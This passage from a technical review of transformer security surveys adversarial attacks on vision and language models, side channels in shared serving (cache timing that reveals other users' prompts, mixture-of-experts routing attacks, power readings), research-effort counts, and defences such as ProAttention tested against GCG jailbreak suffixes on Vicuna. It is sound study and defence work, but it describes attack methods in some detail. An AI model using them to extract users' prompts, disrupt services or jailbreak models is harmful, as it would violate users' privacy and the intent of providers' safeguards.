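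Robust accuracy measures resistance only to the kind of change that the attack makes. Reznik and colleagues therefore generated 1,008 images on which two of the four models disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each model matched 48.6% to 51.3% of the answers. The average had to be about 50%, because each answer matched exactly one model in the pair, but one architecture could have matched people more often than the other, and neither the transformers nor the convolutional networks did so noticeably. Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the images, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

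### Attacks that transfer between models

An attacker without the target's weights can prepare an adversarial image on another model and hope it transfers, meaning it fools the target too. In *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens among six models: one standard vision transformer, two ResNets and three models they call hybrids. Despite the title, all the tasks were ordinary image classification. The team left to future work whether the results hold for detecting malware or network intrusions.

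The paper's method section lists a total of 19,367 adversarial examples per model over three tasks (7,308 + 4,542 + 7,517), although the abstract gives that number for each model and task. Examples made on the transformer transferred 25.7% better than average, and those made on other models transferred to it 56.7% worse than average. Both percentages are relative differences in a score that combines the transfer rates between one model and the other five. They seem to come from one dataset, CIFAR-100, for which the published scores give about 26% and 55%. The pattern was much weaker on another dataset, STL-10.

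The study also includes only one standard transformer, so it can't separate the effects of design from those of training. One of its hybrids, DeiT, contains no convolutions, but the team counts it as a hybrid because it learned from a convolutional teacher.

A model can resist transferred attacks and still be easy to attack directly. Suppose that g is the gradient of the correct label's lead over the next label. For a small change of length ε,

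drop in lead ≈ ε ‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the attacker's direction and the one that lowers the lead fastest. With a lead of 1 and ‖g‖ = 10, a direct attack has cos θ = 1 and needs a change of 0.1. An attack made on a model with a different gradient might have cos θ = 0.1 and would need a change of 1. A low transfer rate may therefore mean only that the two models have different weak directions.

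Mahmood and colleagues attacked the vision transformer ViT-L-16 with adversarial images made on BiT, a large convolutional network, and only 11.8% of them fooled it in their ImageNet test. A gradient attack made directly on ViT-L-16, with the same limit on how much each image could change, fooled it every time. Adversarial images usually transfer more easily between similar models, and anyone can download a vision transformer to use as a better source. Transfer can also be low between models of the same design. Only 25% to 28% of the ImageNet attacks transferred between two BiT models.

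Mahmood and colleagues tried to use this difference as a defence by combining a transformer with a BiT model. The pair resisted attackers who could only send queries or transfer images, but an attack that blended the gradients of both models defeated it.

### When the gradient misleads an attacker

Direct attacks can also fail on a model that is vulnerable. Most of them repeatedly follow the gradient, which a saturated softmax nearly removes, as described earlier. A small change to the input affects a head's output through both its attention weights and its values. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) found that the effect through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller in most layers of the vision transformers it tested. A standard attack therefore alters the content that heads move and largely ignores where they attend, although a larger change to the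 input could redirect them.

The team placed a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the top left corner of 1,000 photographs. It covered 0.5% of the image, or 0.17% for the model with larger images. These are the robust accuracies:

| Attack | ViT-B | ViT-B, larger images | DeiT-B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.0% | 86.4% | 82.0% | 80.6% |
| Random search | 49.8% | 65.9% | 57.3% | 70.8% |
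| Standard gradient attack | 13.5% | 31.2% | 36.0% | 55.1% |
| Also aimed at attention | 2.6% | 13.0% | 33.7% | – |
| Standard, with momentum | 3.1% | 13.2% | 16.8% | 49.0% |
| Aimed at attention, with momentum | 0.1% | 1.9% | 13.1% | – |

The standard attack clearly made the transformers look more robust than they were. But adding momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps, strengthened the attack about as much as targeting attention did on both ViT-B models, and much more on DeiT-B, so part of the problem was a generally weak search. The table also doesn't prove that ResNet-50 is safer, because a patch in the centre might harm a convolutional network more, as Lovisotto and colleagues point out.

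Evidence that attention itself is a weak point comes from DETR, a model that locates objects by passing the output of a convolutional network to a transformer. On 100 images, one version had a detection score of 54.4. A standard attack with a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image lowered the score to 31.8. An attack that targeted only attention in the first transformer layer, ignoring the model's output, lowered it to 2.1. The scoring left out objects that the patch mostly covered, so the damage had spread to distant parts of the image through cross-position dependency. The researchers suspect that DETR's first layer is especially fragile because it receives large activations from the convolutional network, so other transformers may be less exposed.

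Rounding can remove the gradient altogether. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that an exponential rounds to zero when its exponent falls below about −16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic or −103 in 32-bit arithmetic. If a token's score is 20 below the highest, a 16-bit softmax gives it no weight and no gradient, so the attack cannot detect that a higher score would matter. *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Jain and Dutta, 2024) found that this kind of underflow in attention can weaken several well-known attacks.

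The same rounding can cause failures without any attacker. *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) examines ALiBi, a method of representing position that lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance. With a penalty of 0.5 per token and otherwise equal scores, an attention head's weights round to zero for tokens more than about 35 positions away in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 210 in 32-bit. Softmax is therefore guaranteed to give every visible token some weight only in exact arithmetic.

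### How an evaluation can detect the problem

One easily checked sign of misleading gradients is robust accuracy that rises as the limit on the attacker's changes grows. This should never happen, because an attacker allowed larger changes can still make all the smaller ones. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this, as well as gradients of exactly zero, in convolutional networks that had become extremely confident, so misleading gradients are not unique to attention. The gap in robust accuracy between a one-step attack and a longer one, described earlier for a vision transformer, was even wider in one of Mahmood and colleagues' BiT networks (85.2% against 0%).

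A tester can also strengthen the attack until the result stops changing. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) removed the final softmax from the attack's objective and kept doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling. For a transformer, the tester should also measure how much of the gradient passes through the attention weights and include an adaptive attack that targets those weights.

Random search, which needs no gradient, is also a common check. If it beats a gradient attack, the gradient must be misleading. But a gradient attack that beats random search may still be unreliable. In the patch experiment, ViT-B kept 49.8% accuracy under random search, far more than under the standard gradient attack, yet the standard attack still missed most of the remaining weakness.

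Weak attacks can even reverse the ranking of two models. In tests by Shao and colleagues, a smaller Swin model scored 40.0% to the ResNet's 28.2% under a 40-step gradient attack, but only 7.9% to the ResNet's 13.2% under the stronger AutoAttack.

### Which heads make a model robust?

Attacks can also help locate robustness inside a model. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and two adversarially trained versions of it, FARE and TeCoA. They replaced standard CLIP's modules with FARE's one at a time, starting from the input. On Caltech256, a set of images of everyday objects, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 55.0% after they replaced the embedding layer, and to 80.7% after they also replaced the first attention layer. Replacing later modules added little.

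They then divided the credit among the heads of FARE's first attention layer using Shapley values. The Shapley value of head i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of heads, the sum runs over every group S that excludes head i, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the model's robustness when only the heads in S are active. The formula averages what a head adds over all the orders in which the heads could join. Suppose robustness is 0 with no heads, 50 with A alone, 10 with B alone and 80 with both. A adds 50 if it joins first and 70 if it joins second, so its value is 60. B adds 10 or 30, so its value is 20. The two values sum to 80.

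The heads with the highest values attended mostly to blank white regions, whatever the image contained. A few heads had negative values and attended to objects, much as heads in standard CLIP do. Nie and colleagues conclude that robust models ignore fragile detail at this stage. In support, they report that the first attention layer of FARE gives almost the same output for different images, with an average cosine similarity of 0.985, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP.

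Parts of this result hold beyond FARE. TeCoA's first attention layer was almost as insensitive to the image (0.98), and replacing modules gave similar results with TeCoA and on four more datasets. But the Shapley analysis covers only FARE and Caltech256. Both models also start from CLIP and were trained on attacks against the same photographs, so their similarity is weak evidence for what Nie and colleagues call a universal mechanism.

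Replacing modules from the input upwards also tests only one of the many orders that a Shapley value would average, and this order may favour the early layers. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) found that the effects of an attack on an ordinary vision transformer were small in the first three layers and grew in later ones, and that they spread sooner in feed-forward layers than in attention. The two findings are compatible, because if an early layer blocks a small change, later layers have nothing to amplify. But Islam and colleagues chose an attack that alters the final representation, which favours large effects near the end.

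A more serious doubt is that the attacks may have been too weak for the altered models. FARE's average accuracy on 16 datasets was 56.2% without an attack, and 54.6%, 54.5% and 54.5% under one of the gradient attacks at one, two and four brightness levels. Under AutoAttack at four levels it lost only 3.4 points, whereas the four models listed by Reznik and colleagues lost 17 to 29. A defence that Nie and colleagues trained on 2,000 images reached 64.0% on ImageNet, higher than the fully adversarially trained Swin-L. The defence may be unusually good, but images made against standard CLIP and merely transferred to the altered models would produce a similar pattern.

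The Shapley values are only as reliable as the attack used to compute v(S). Each group of heads is in effect a different model, so images that fool one group may not be the worst case for another. With 16 heads, a strict analysis would need a new attack on each of the 65,536 groups.

### From image classifiers to language models

The comparison between transformers and convolutional networks matters little for chatbots, because the leading ones are not convolutional. For text classifiers, Shao and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which transformers usually resisted word and character substitutions better than older designs. Given the results of Bai and colleagues, that advantage should not be attributed to architecture unless the models were trained in comparable ways.

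The difficulty of testing does carry over to language models. They use the same softmax, so their gradients can mislead in the same way. Gradients are also a poorer guide for text, because an attacker has to replace whole tokens. With the vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b, there are about 10^106 possible strings of 20 tokens, so a failed search is even weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack on an image.

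Robust accuracy at four brightness levels has no direct equivalent for text, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a long jailbreak may leave the request the same. The DETR result still suggests a risk for language models, since text inserted into a document could draw attention as the patch did. A decoder's mask would not protect the answer, because it protects only the positions before the inserted text and the answer comes after it. But this is an inference from an object detector, and attacks on chatbots may work mainly through the meaning of the inserted words.

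The image results apply most directly to language models that also accept pictures, because pictures, unlike text, can be changed by tiny amounts. Nie and colleagues attacked two such models, LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, by changing 300 photographs by up to 16 brightness levels. LLaVA's captions correctly identified the chosen object in 21.3% of cases and Qwen3-VL's in 28.7%, compared with 100% before the attack. Because the captions were open-ended, the team scored each one only on whether it identified the original object, so a vague caption counts as the same failure as one that names the wrong object.

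## Is security studied as closely as performance?

Several papers on transformer security begin by saying that other researchers neglect the subject. In *ProTransformer*, Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024) write that most research on transformer architectures focuses on accuracy and efficiency and largely ignores security and robustness. They cite two surveys from 2022, one of efficient transformers and one of transformers in computer vision. The first is limited to work on efficiency, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the field.

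Their own list of earlier defences supports a narrower claim, with ten defences for text models that work with any architecture and only four that change the transformer itself. Three of those four suit a single task, such as text-to-speech or reading tables. But authors choose which earlier papers to list, and a short list makes their new method look more necessary.

*Transformers: A Security Perspective*, a survey by Latibari and others in IEEE Access (2024), covers software and hardware vulnerabilities, according to Mondal and Jagtap. *Transformers for Secure Hardware Systems* (2025), a later survey by the same lead author with Nazari and colleagues, covers transformers as tools for detecting malware, counterfeit chips and malicious changes to a chip's design. *Is Attention All Security Domain Needs* (2025) also reviews uses of attention in cybersecurity. According to the review, researchers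 study isolated aspects, such as robustness and confidentiality, but overlook comprehensive evaluations of the mechanism's weaknesses. Its abstract uses "SAM" for both "self-attention mechanism" and "Security Assurance Metrics", so it is unclear which studies the review covers. A search for papers on "transformers" and "security" would return work on both attacks on transformers and their use in security, so a keyword count would overstate how much research concerns attacks.

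Mondal and Jagtap make a different claim, that the success of transformers has outpaced researchers' ability to explain or guarantee their behaviour. This claim is about what researchers have achieved rather than how much effort they have made. They could spend as much time on security as on performance and still know less about security, because a benchmark score is much easier to obtain than a proof.

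### What the counts show

Measuring research effort requires counting papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University trained a classifier to find articles on AI safety, which it defines broadly enough to include security. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 such articles in English between 2018 and 2023. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, and found 2,328 on safety. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searched for papers on the limitations of language models and sorted them by topic.

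| Count | What the researchers measured | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Safety and security articles among all AI articles | 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Safety papers among all papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019 | 0.3% |
| | | 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% |
| Kostikova and colleagues | Security risks among preprints on the limitations of language models | January 2022 to March 2025 | 15.9% |

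The percentages differ so much because they are shares of different totals. The 15.9% amounts to about 1,950 preprints, which is 4.4% of the roughly 44,000 in the collection that mention language models. Among the conference papers, 298 concern adversarial robustness, 286 red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) and 199 safeguards, together making up 1.4% of all accepted papers. The real share is probably higher, because the classifier may have put some studies of attacks in a separate category for reliability and explainability.

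Topic counts also depend on how papers are grouped. When Kostikova and colleagues grouped the same preprints with a second method, the largest topic was "trustworthiness", at 21.0%. But the model that selected their papers was fairly reliable. Its ratings agreed with people's ratings almost as well as people agreed with one another (0.74 versus 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement).

For language models, at least, these numbers contradict the claim that researchers largely ignore security. Nearly 2,000 preprints on the subject appeared in little more than three years. The number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS. Security's small share of the total doesn't prove neglect, because AI research also includes medicine, robotics and hundreds of other applications, and nobody has shown what the right share would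 be. It would be more useful to know what proportion of new designs someone attacks before companies deploy them, but none of these counts measures that.

### Other gaps that a count can miss

Researchers could publish thousands of security papers and still neglect how models work internally. Interpretability is the largest safety topic in the conference data, with 657 papers, more than twice as many as adversarial robustness. But the classifier assigned each paper to only one topic, so the data don't show how many papers use a model's internals to explain or prevent an attack. One jailbreak preprint quoted by Kostikova and colleagues describes optimising suffixes until four models give harmful answers, and reports a success rate of 92%. A study like this shows that a weakness exists, but not where in the model it is.

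The models that researchers can verify are also, as described earlier, hundreds of times smaller than those companies deploy. The gap is much smaller for tests that need only ordinary access to a service. *RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how unevenly certain prompts load the experts in 13 models, including gpt-oss-120b. The size gap therefore comes mostly from the difficulty of analysing internals, and more papers alone would not close it.

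The following cases all began with a way to save computation. These methods let one customer's request affect another's, which extends the problem of interdependence beyond a single model.

### Shared caches reveal other users' prompts

While a server processes a prompt, it stores the keys and values for every token. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the server can reuse them and start answering sooner. In a decoder this reuse is exact, because the mask prevents later tokens from influencing earlier ones. The server saves the most computation when all customers share one cache, but then a sender can tell from a fast reply that someone else recently sent the same opening.

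In autumn 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 companies that sell access to language models (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They used one account to send prompts of 5,000 random letters, then another to send prompts with the same first 95%. They compared 250 response times for the second set with 250 for entirely new prompts. Eight companies cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache between customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, though only for an embedding model, which turns text into vectors. Its chat model shared a cache only within each organisation.

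From the same timings, Gu and colleagues learned that OpenAI's embedding model is a decoder, which OpenAI had not disclosed. An encoder has no causal mask, so the keys and values for the start of a prompt depend on how the prompt ends, and the server cannot reuse them for a prompt with a different ending. After Gu and colleagues reported their findings, at least five companies made changes, such as no longer sharing the cache between organisations.

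Confirming a guess is less serious than reading an unknown prompt, but an attacker can sometimes recover an unknown prompt by guessing one token at a time. In a simulation in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), the attacker recovered 91.5% of tokens, using about 119 queries per recovered token. The paper suggests sharing text only in blocks of several tokens. Blocks are harder to guess because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with their length, but an attacker who already suspects a particular text can still check it.

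A more reliable remedy is a separate cache for each user. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) separates users' entries by adding a secret value, tied to the user's identity, to each cache entry's label. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* that separation increased the time to the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% with Llama-2-13B and by 8.3% to 38.9% with the 70-billion-parameter version.

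The delay caused by separating users' caches depends on how often different people send the same text. In one collection of chats, Chu and colleagues measured a cache reuse rate of 25.5% between users and 7.1% within one user's prompts. In a collection of longer conversations, the rates were 9.5% between users and 31.5% within one user's prompts, so separate caches would keep most of the benefit of reuse. Their system, SafeKV, treats all text as private until a background check classifies it as safe to share. It reduced the delay caused by separation by up to 41%.

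*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows that a provider that keeps one cache cannot hide cache hits just by delaying the fast replies. A server works in steps, and each step processes a limited number of tokens from the requests in the queue. When part of a request's text is in the cache, that request needs less computation, and every request behind it moves forward. On an otherwise idle server, finding 1,024 tokens in the cache made all 16 requests behind that one finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore detect the cache hit by timing their own requests in the queue, even if the provider completely disguises the timing of the first request.

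Sun and Xiao measure success by an attacker's advantage:

advantage = P(answers "cached" | text is in the cache) − P(answers "cached" | text is not in the cache)

The attacker's advantage is 0 for guessing and 1 for always being right. On a single server running at up to half its capacity, one attempt gave an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. With several servers behind a router, the attack needed texts of at least 4,096 tokens, and its advantage ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. These results cover checking a text the attacker already has in mind, not reconstructing an unknown one.

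| Remedy | Cost in speed | Effect on this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each account | First token up to 38.9% later in the tests by Chu and colleagues | Stops it between accounts |
| Share only text that seems harmless | Less than full separation | Fails for any text that remains shared |
| Delay fast replies so that they look slow | Loses the saving for those replies | Advantage still 0.96 to 0.99 |
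| Random delay for every reply | 0.15 to 4.9 seconds on average | Reduces the advantage to 0.1 |

Sun and Xiao also prove that better engineering cannot remove the conflict. Suppose that whether another account has sent a text changes the probability of anything an attacker might observe by at most ε. Then a customer with ordinary rate limits gains at most on the order of kε from text written by k other accounts. If nothing leaks, ε is 0 and customers gain nothing from one another's text, so only the provider can keep the savings. The proof does not cover mixture-of-experts models, whose processing time depends on the text, although the attack worked on one.

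Separate accounts don't protect everyone either. A reseller may serve thousands of people through one account, and the model provider cannot tell them apart unless the reseller passes on that information.

### Users compete for the same experts

Servers process prompts from several users together in a batch. In an ordinary model, each user's answer should not depend on the others in the batch. In a mixture-of-experts model it can, if the designers limit how many tokens each expert may accept. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual limit as

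capacity = k C B T / n, rounded to a whole number

where n is the number of experts, k is the number that each token uses, B is the number of prompts in the batch and T is the number of tokens in each. The designers choose C to leave some spare room. If an expert is full when a token arrives, the token skips it and continues unchanged through the residual stream.

Hayes and colleagues demonstrated the danger on Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Its standard version has no capacity limit, so they added one. With C = 1.6 and a batch of eight 12-token prompts, each expert could accept 38 of the 96 tokens. The attacker wrote the first seven prompts, and the victim wrote the last, asking for 1 + 1. A random search found attacker text that filled one expert and displaced one of the victim's tokens, which changed the model's most likely answer from 2 to 1.

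The experiment gave the attacker unrealistic control over the batch, and the attack failed once each expert could accept at least half of all the tokens. Half may not be a safe limit, though, because random search is a weak form of attack. Removing the limit stops the attack, but experts may then need more memory and computation. Other remedies include shuffling the batch and choosing experts partly at random. For sensitive questions, Hayes and colleagues suggest running the model twice with the prompts in a different order and comparing the answers, which roughly doubles the computation. They did not measure how much any remedy slows a server.

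Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that designers already knew dropping tokens can make answers worse. Designers had studied the capacity limit as a trade-off between quality and efficiency, whereas an attacker uses it to influence someone else's answer. An ordinary benchmark would not reveal this attack because it contains no hostile prompts that compete for the same experts.

A related design can reveal what the victim wrote. In expert-choice routing, introduced in 2022 to balance the load across experts, each expert selects the tokens in the batch that it rates highest. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) shows how an attacker can exploit ties in these ratings. If the attacker guesses the victim's next token correctly, the guessed token and the victim's token get the same rating, and their order in the batch decides which one the expert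 accepts. Swapping the order then changes the attacker's output, which confirms the guess.

This attack recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages, but each message was a common English word of at most 11 letters. The model consisted of Mixtral's first two blocks with altered routing. The attacker had a copy of the model and controlled the batch. Without shortcuts, the method has to consider 2^(DN) possible routes for each guess, where D is the number of layers and N is the number of experts in each. That is 65,536 for two layers with eight experts and about 10^77 for all 32 layers of Mixtral. Yona and colleagues say the attack is not yet feasible against real systems. To prevent it, they recommend keeping different users' data independent or adding randomness, but they do not report how much either measure would slow the model.

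They conclude that "studying any one component in isolation may give the appearance of safety", and this lesson applies to analysing transformers in general. An expert, a router and a batching program can each work as intended but leak a prompt when combined.

Slowing other users down is much easier than reading their prompts. Large services spread the experts over several processors, and all of these have to finish before the model can continue. During training, developers penalise uneven use of the experts, which works well for ordinary text. But Huang and colleagues found that a prompt made of one repeated token sends nearly all its tokens to the same few experts, because identical tokens produce very similar vectors. With M processors that each hold E experts, the busiest processor can receive at most

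min(k, E) / (k / M)

times its fair share. For gpt-oss-120b on eight processors, k is 4 and E is 16, so the maximum is 8. For Mixtral on eight processors, k is 2 and E is 1, so it is 4.

The slowdown was smaller in practice, partly because the busiest experts are often on different processors. Other users still waited 20% to 148% longer for their first token on widely used models running on eight processors. Two of the 13 models in the study use linear attention, and their experts were susceptible too. Huang and colleagues recommend spreading experts over fewer processors, though this is less efficient.

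Dense models, which have no experts, can still show some of these effects. Some programs round the activations of a whole batch using one scale, so each user's rounding depends on the other users' data. *Quantamination* (2026) shows that this can leak information between users. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) examined whether batching affects safety behaviour. Across 15 models, between 0% and 2.39% of outcomes changed, and safety behaviour was about as stable as other abilities. These changes were accidental, and someone who could choose the other prompts in the batch might cause more.

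### Power and heat reveal a model's design

Cloud companies also save money by dividing one graphics processor among several customers. Each customer gets separate memory and computing units, but the power and temperature sensors measure the whole chip, and customers can read them without administrator rights. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used these readings to identify which transformer another customer was running.

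The power readings depend on the architecture. When a decoder generates text, it processes a longer sequence at every step, so its power use rises in steps. In the team's first test, a small transformer with an encoder and a decoder showed this pattern, while a convolutional network used a steady 27.5 watts. The team then trained a classifier on 120-second recordings, each with seven readings per second. It identified the family of a language model with an average accuracy of 89%, and that of a vision transformer with 85%. Within a family, it determined the number of layers or attention heads with 100% accuracy. The classifier's performance fell only slightly when other programs ran on the same processor.

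These figures make the attack look more general than it is. The classifier chose among only eight language models, all of which it had been trained to recognize. Four belong to the T5 family, so a classifier that always answered "T5" would be right half the time. The 100% accuracy within Meta's family came from distinguishing two models, one with twice as many layers as the other. All eight are encoder-decoder models with at most about 3 billion parameters, so the experiment did not test whether the method works on current chatbots.

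Chaudhuri and colleagues also used the leaked details to build substitutes for two vision transformers. Adversarial images made using the substitutes fooled the originals in 83% to 99% of cases. The researchers did not test substitutes with a different number of layers or heads, so it is unclear how much the leaked details helped.

The simplest remedy is to let only administrators read the sensors. This should not slow the model, though customers would lose a way to monitor their own workload. The researchers also suggest switching at random between smaller versions of a model to disguise its design. They have not measured the drawbacks of either remedy. Nvidia told them that operators should disable these readings for security-sensitive uses, including divided processors.

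### Who has a reason to look for such weaknesses?

Providers benefit directly from speed. Chu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that caching can shorten the wait for the first token by up to 73%. Customers notice that improvement, but they cannot see whether a stranger has probed the cache. A provider that separates its customers' caches therefore gives up speed that customers notice for protection they cannot easily verify. Independent tests can prompt providers to act, and several companies altered their systems in response to the audit by Gu and colleagues. Such tests don't always lead to changes, though. The vLLM maintainers rejected the cache-corruption patch.

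Universities publish much of the research on safety. ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, counts 646 articles from Carnegie Mellon University, 326 from Microsoft, 194 from Amazon and 83 from Nvidia. But companies also do security work they never publish, so these counts don't measure their total effort.

Academic researchers have little obvious reason to avoid the subject. According to ETO, the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article 16, though a few famous papers could account for much of that difference. Funding from organisations dedicated to safety does not explain the growth in safety papers. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 had a link to such an organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026, so most of the new authors seem to come from the wider field. The difficulty of the analysis and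 the drawbacks of the remedies explain the remaining gaps more convincingly than a lack of academic interest does.

### Is it enough to test a model's outputs?

A company might reply that it doesn't need to understand a model's internals if thorough testing shows that the model behaves acceptably. The history that Mondal and Jagtap recount could support this view, since engineers built useful steam engines long before scientists could explain them.

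Testing only the text of the answers would have missed most of the weaknesses in this section. Caching part of a prompt changes the response time but not the answer. Power readings are not part of the answer either, and testing one prompt at a time never fills an expert's capacity with other people's tokens. But Gu and colleagues discovered the shared caches without looking inside any model, by timing replies to ordinary accounts. These cases therefore support wider testing, which includes response times and several users at once, more than they support analysing every layer.

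Testing on normal traffic can estimate how often a model fails by accident, but not how well it resists attackers, who look for untypical prompts. Adding more categories of test does not remove this limit. Suppose a company tries 10,000 prompts drawn at random from its normal traffic and finds no failures. It can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of such prompts cause one, though a service with 100 million requests a day could still have up to 30,000 failures daily.

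How much this matters depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone can correct it. A company that runs its own chatbot can watch for new attacks and block them, so testing and monitoring may be enough if a single failure does little harm. A developer that releases a model's weights cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded. Attackers can study those copies as closely as they like, and may know more about the model's weaknesses than a developer who has tested only its outputs.

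## Can transformers be built to be easier to analyse or harder to attack?

Developers who cannot rule out every attack by testing can try to change the design instead. Some proposed designs aim to make a transformer harder to attack, and others aim to make it easier to understand. A model that is easier to understand is not necessarily harder to attack, because attackers can study it too.

| Difficulty | Proposed design | What it changes | Largest transformer tested |
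|---|---|---|---|
| One unusual token can shift a head's average a long way | Robust averaging | Attention | 7 billion weights |
| No useful limit on how much a change can grow | L2 attention | Attention | 18 layers |
| | Lipschitz-constrained training | All layers | 145 million weights |
| Too many interactions between components | Weight-sparse transformers | All weight matrices | Tens of millions of non-zero weights |
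| | Gated attention | Attention | 7 billion weights |
| No boundary between instructions and data | Rotated embeddings | The vectors that enter the first layer | Models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families |

### Averages that resist outliers

An attention head returns the weighted average z = Σ aⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the value vector of token j and aⱼ is its attention weight. The same z is also the point that minimises

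Σ aⱼ ‖vⱼ − z‖²

The gradient of this sum is 2 Σ aⱼ (z − vⱼ). Setting it to zero gives back z = Σ aⱼvⱼ, because the weights sum to one. Hou and colleagues built their method, ProAttention, on this observation. Squaring makes a distance of 6 count 36 times as much as a distance of 1, so a single outlier can move the minimum far.

Suppose a head gives equal weight to four tokens with values 0, 1, 2 and 1. Their average is 1. If an attacker changes the last value to 9, the average rises to 3. ProAttention replaces the squared distance with a penalty that stops growing once the distance r reaches a threshold γ:

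ρ(r) = r − r²/(2γ) for r < γ, and γ/2 for larger r

To minimise the new sum, the method starts from the ordinary average and multiplies each attention weight by

wⱼ = max(1/rⱼ − 1/γ, 0)

where rⱼ is the distance between vⱼ and the current average. It then rescales the weights so that they sum to one, averages again and repeats. With γ = 4, the first round looks like this:

| Value | Distance from the average (3) | Factor w | New attention weight |
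|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.083 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The new average is 1.62. Two more rounds bring it to 1.48 and 1.32, much closer to the original 1.

Real attacks may be less obvious. Hou and colleagues measured altered tokens in BERT on film reviews and found squared distances from the correct output of 6.2 to 8.1, depending on the layer, which are distances of about 2.5 to 2.8. With γ = 4, the method would give such a token less weight but would not remove it.

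ProAttention also relies on its starting attention weights, which an attacker can influence. Suppose the altered token in the example also gets a higher score, giving it 0.7 of the weight and the others 0.1 each. The ordinary average is then 6.6. All three unaltered values are more than 4 away from it, so the method discards them and returns 9. The defence makes the error worse because it treats values far from the starting average as outliers.

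### Gains in points, and the cost in time

The main test used TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. On news articles, ProAttention raised accuracy under attack from 19.7% to 39.2% for BERT and from 13.0% to 24.4% for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. The published gains of 19.5% and 11.4% are percentage points, equivalent to relative gains of 99% and 88%. The gain depends on the attack, and RoBERTa gained only 1.8 points against TextBugger.

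These gains required no retraining. Adversarial training alone raised BERT to 42.1%, slightly more than ProAttention did, and the two together reached 56.8%.

In a separate comparison of settings, BERT reached 39.2% with five rounds of reweighting and 37.8% with three. Three rounds raised the running time from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds, and five roughly tripled it to 19.9. Accuracy without an attack fell by about one point.

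The cost in accuracy was larger for images. The main table for a vision transformer on small photographs combines the best results from different settings, and the settings with strong results under attack had lower accuracy on clean images:

| Setting | No attack | One brightness level | Four levels | Eight levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 98.7% | 34.6% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| ProAttention, as listed in the main table | 98.4% | 77.4% | 48.1% | 33.4% |
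| Three rounds, γ = 2 | 98.4% | 56.4% | 6.2% | 3.0% |
| Eight rounds, γ = 4 | 91.4% | 76.2% | 47.2% | 33.4% |

Some of the settings tested keep accuracy almost unchanged and others give strong resistance to this attack, but none does both. One of the text results has the same problem. For DistilBERT on a test of logical entailment, the paper pairs 63.3% accuracy without an attack with 28.2% under TextFooler, but the setting that achieved 28.2% scored only 56.0% without an attack.

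The image results also show a sign of misleading gradients. With five rounds, γ = 4 and changes limited to one brightness level, accuracy was 74.4% after a single-step attack but 76.8% after seven steps. More steps should do at least as much damage, and with ordinary attention they cut accuracy from 60.4% to 34.6%. The seven-step attack may have been inefficient because it moved two brightness levels at a time, twice the limit. Whatever the cause, it did not find the worst images, so the true robust accuracy is lower than the table shows.

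### An adaptive test

Hou and colleagues did try a stronger attack on the chatbot Vicuna-7B. They used GCG, which follows gradients to find a string of odd characters that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests. For chatbots they chose a milder penalty, whose threshold δ determines how soon a token starts to lose influence. They first used strings made against an undefended model, then ran the search directly on the defended one:

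| Model | Success of transferred attacks | Success of direct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, ordinary attention | 91.8% | 87.4% |
| ProAttention, δ = 0.1 | 1.8% | – |
| ProAttention, δ = 0.3 | 21.8% | 78.6% |
| ProAttention, δ = 0.5 | 36.4% | 82.4% |

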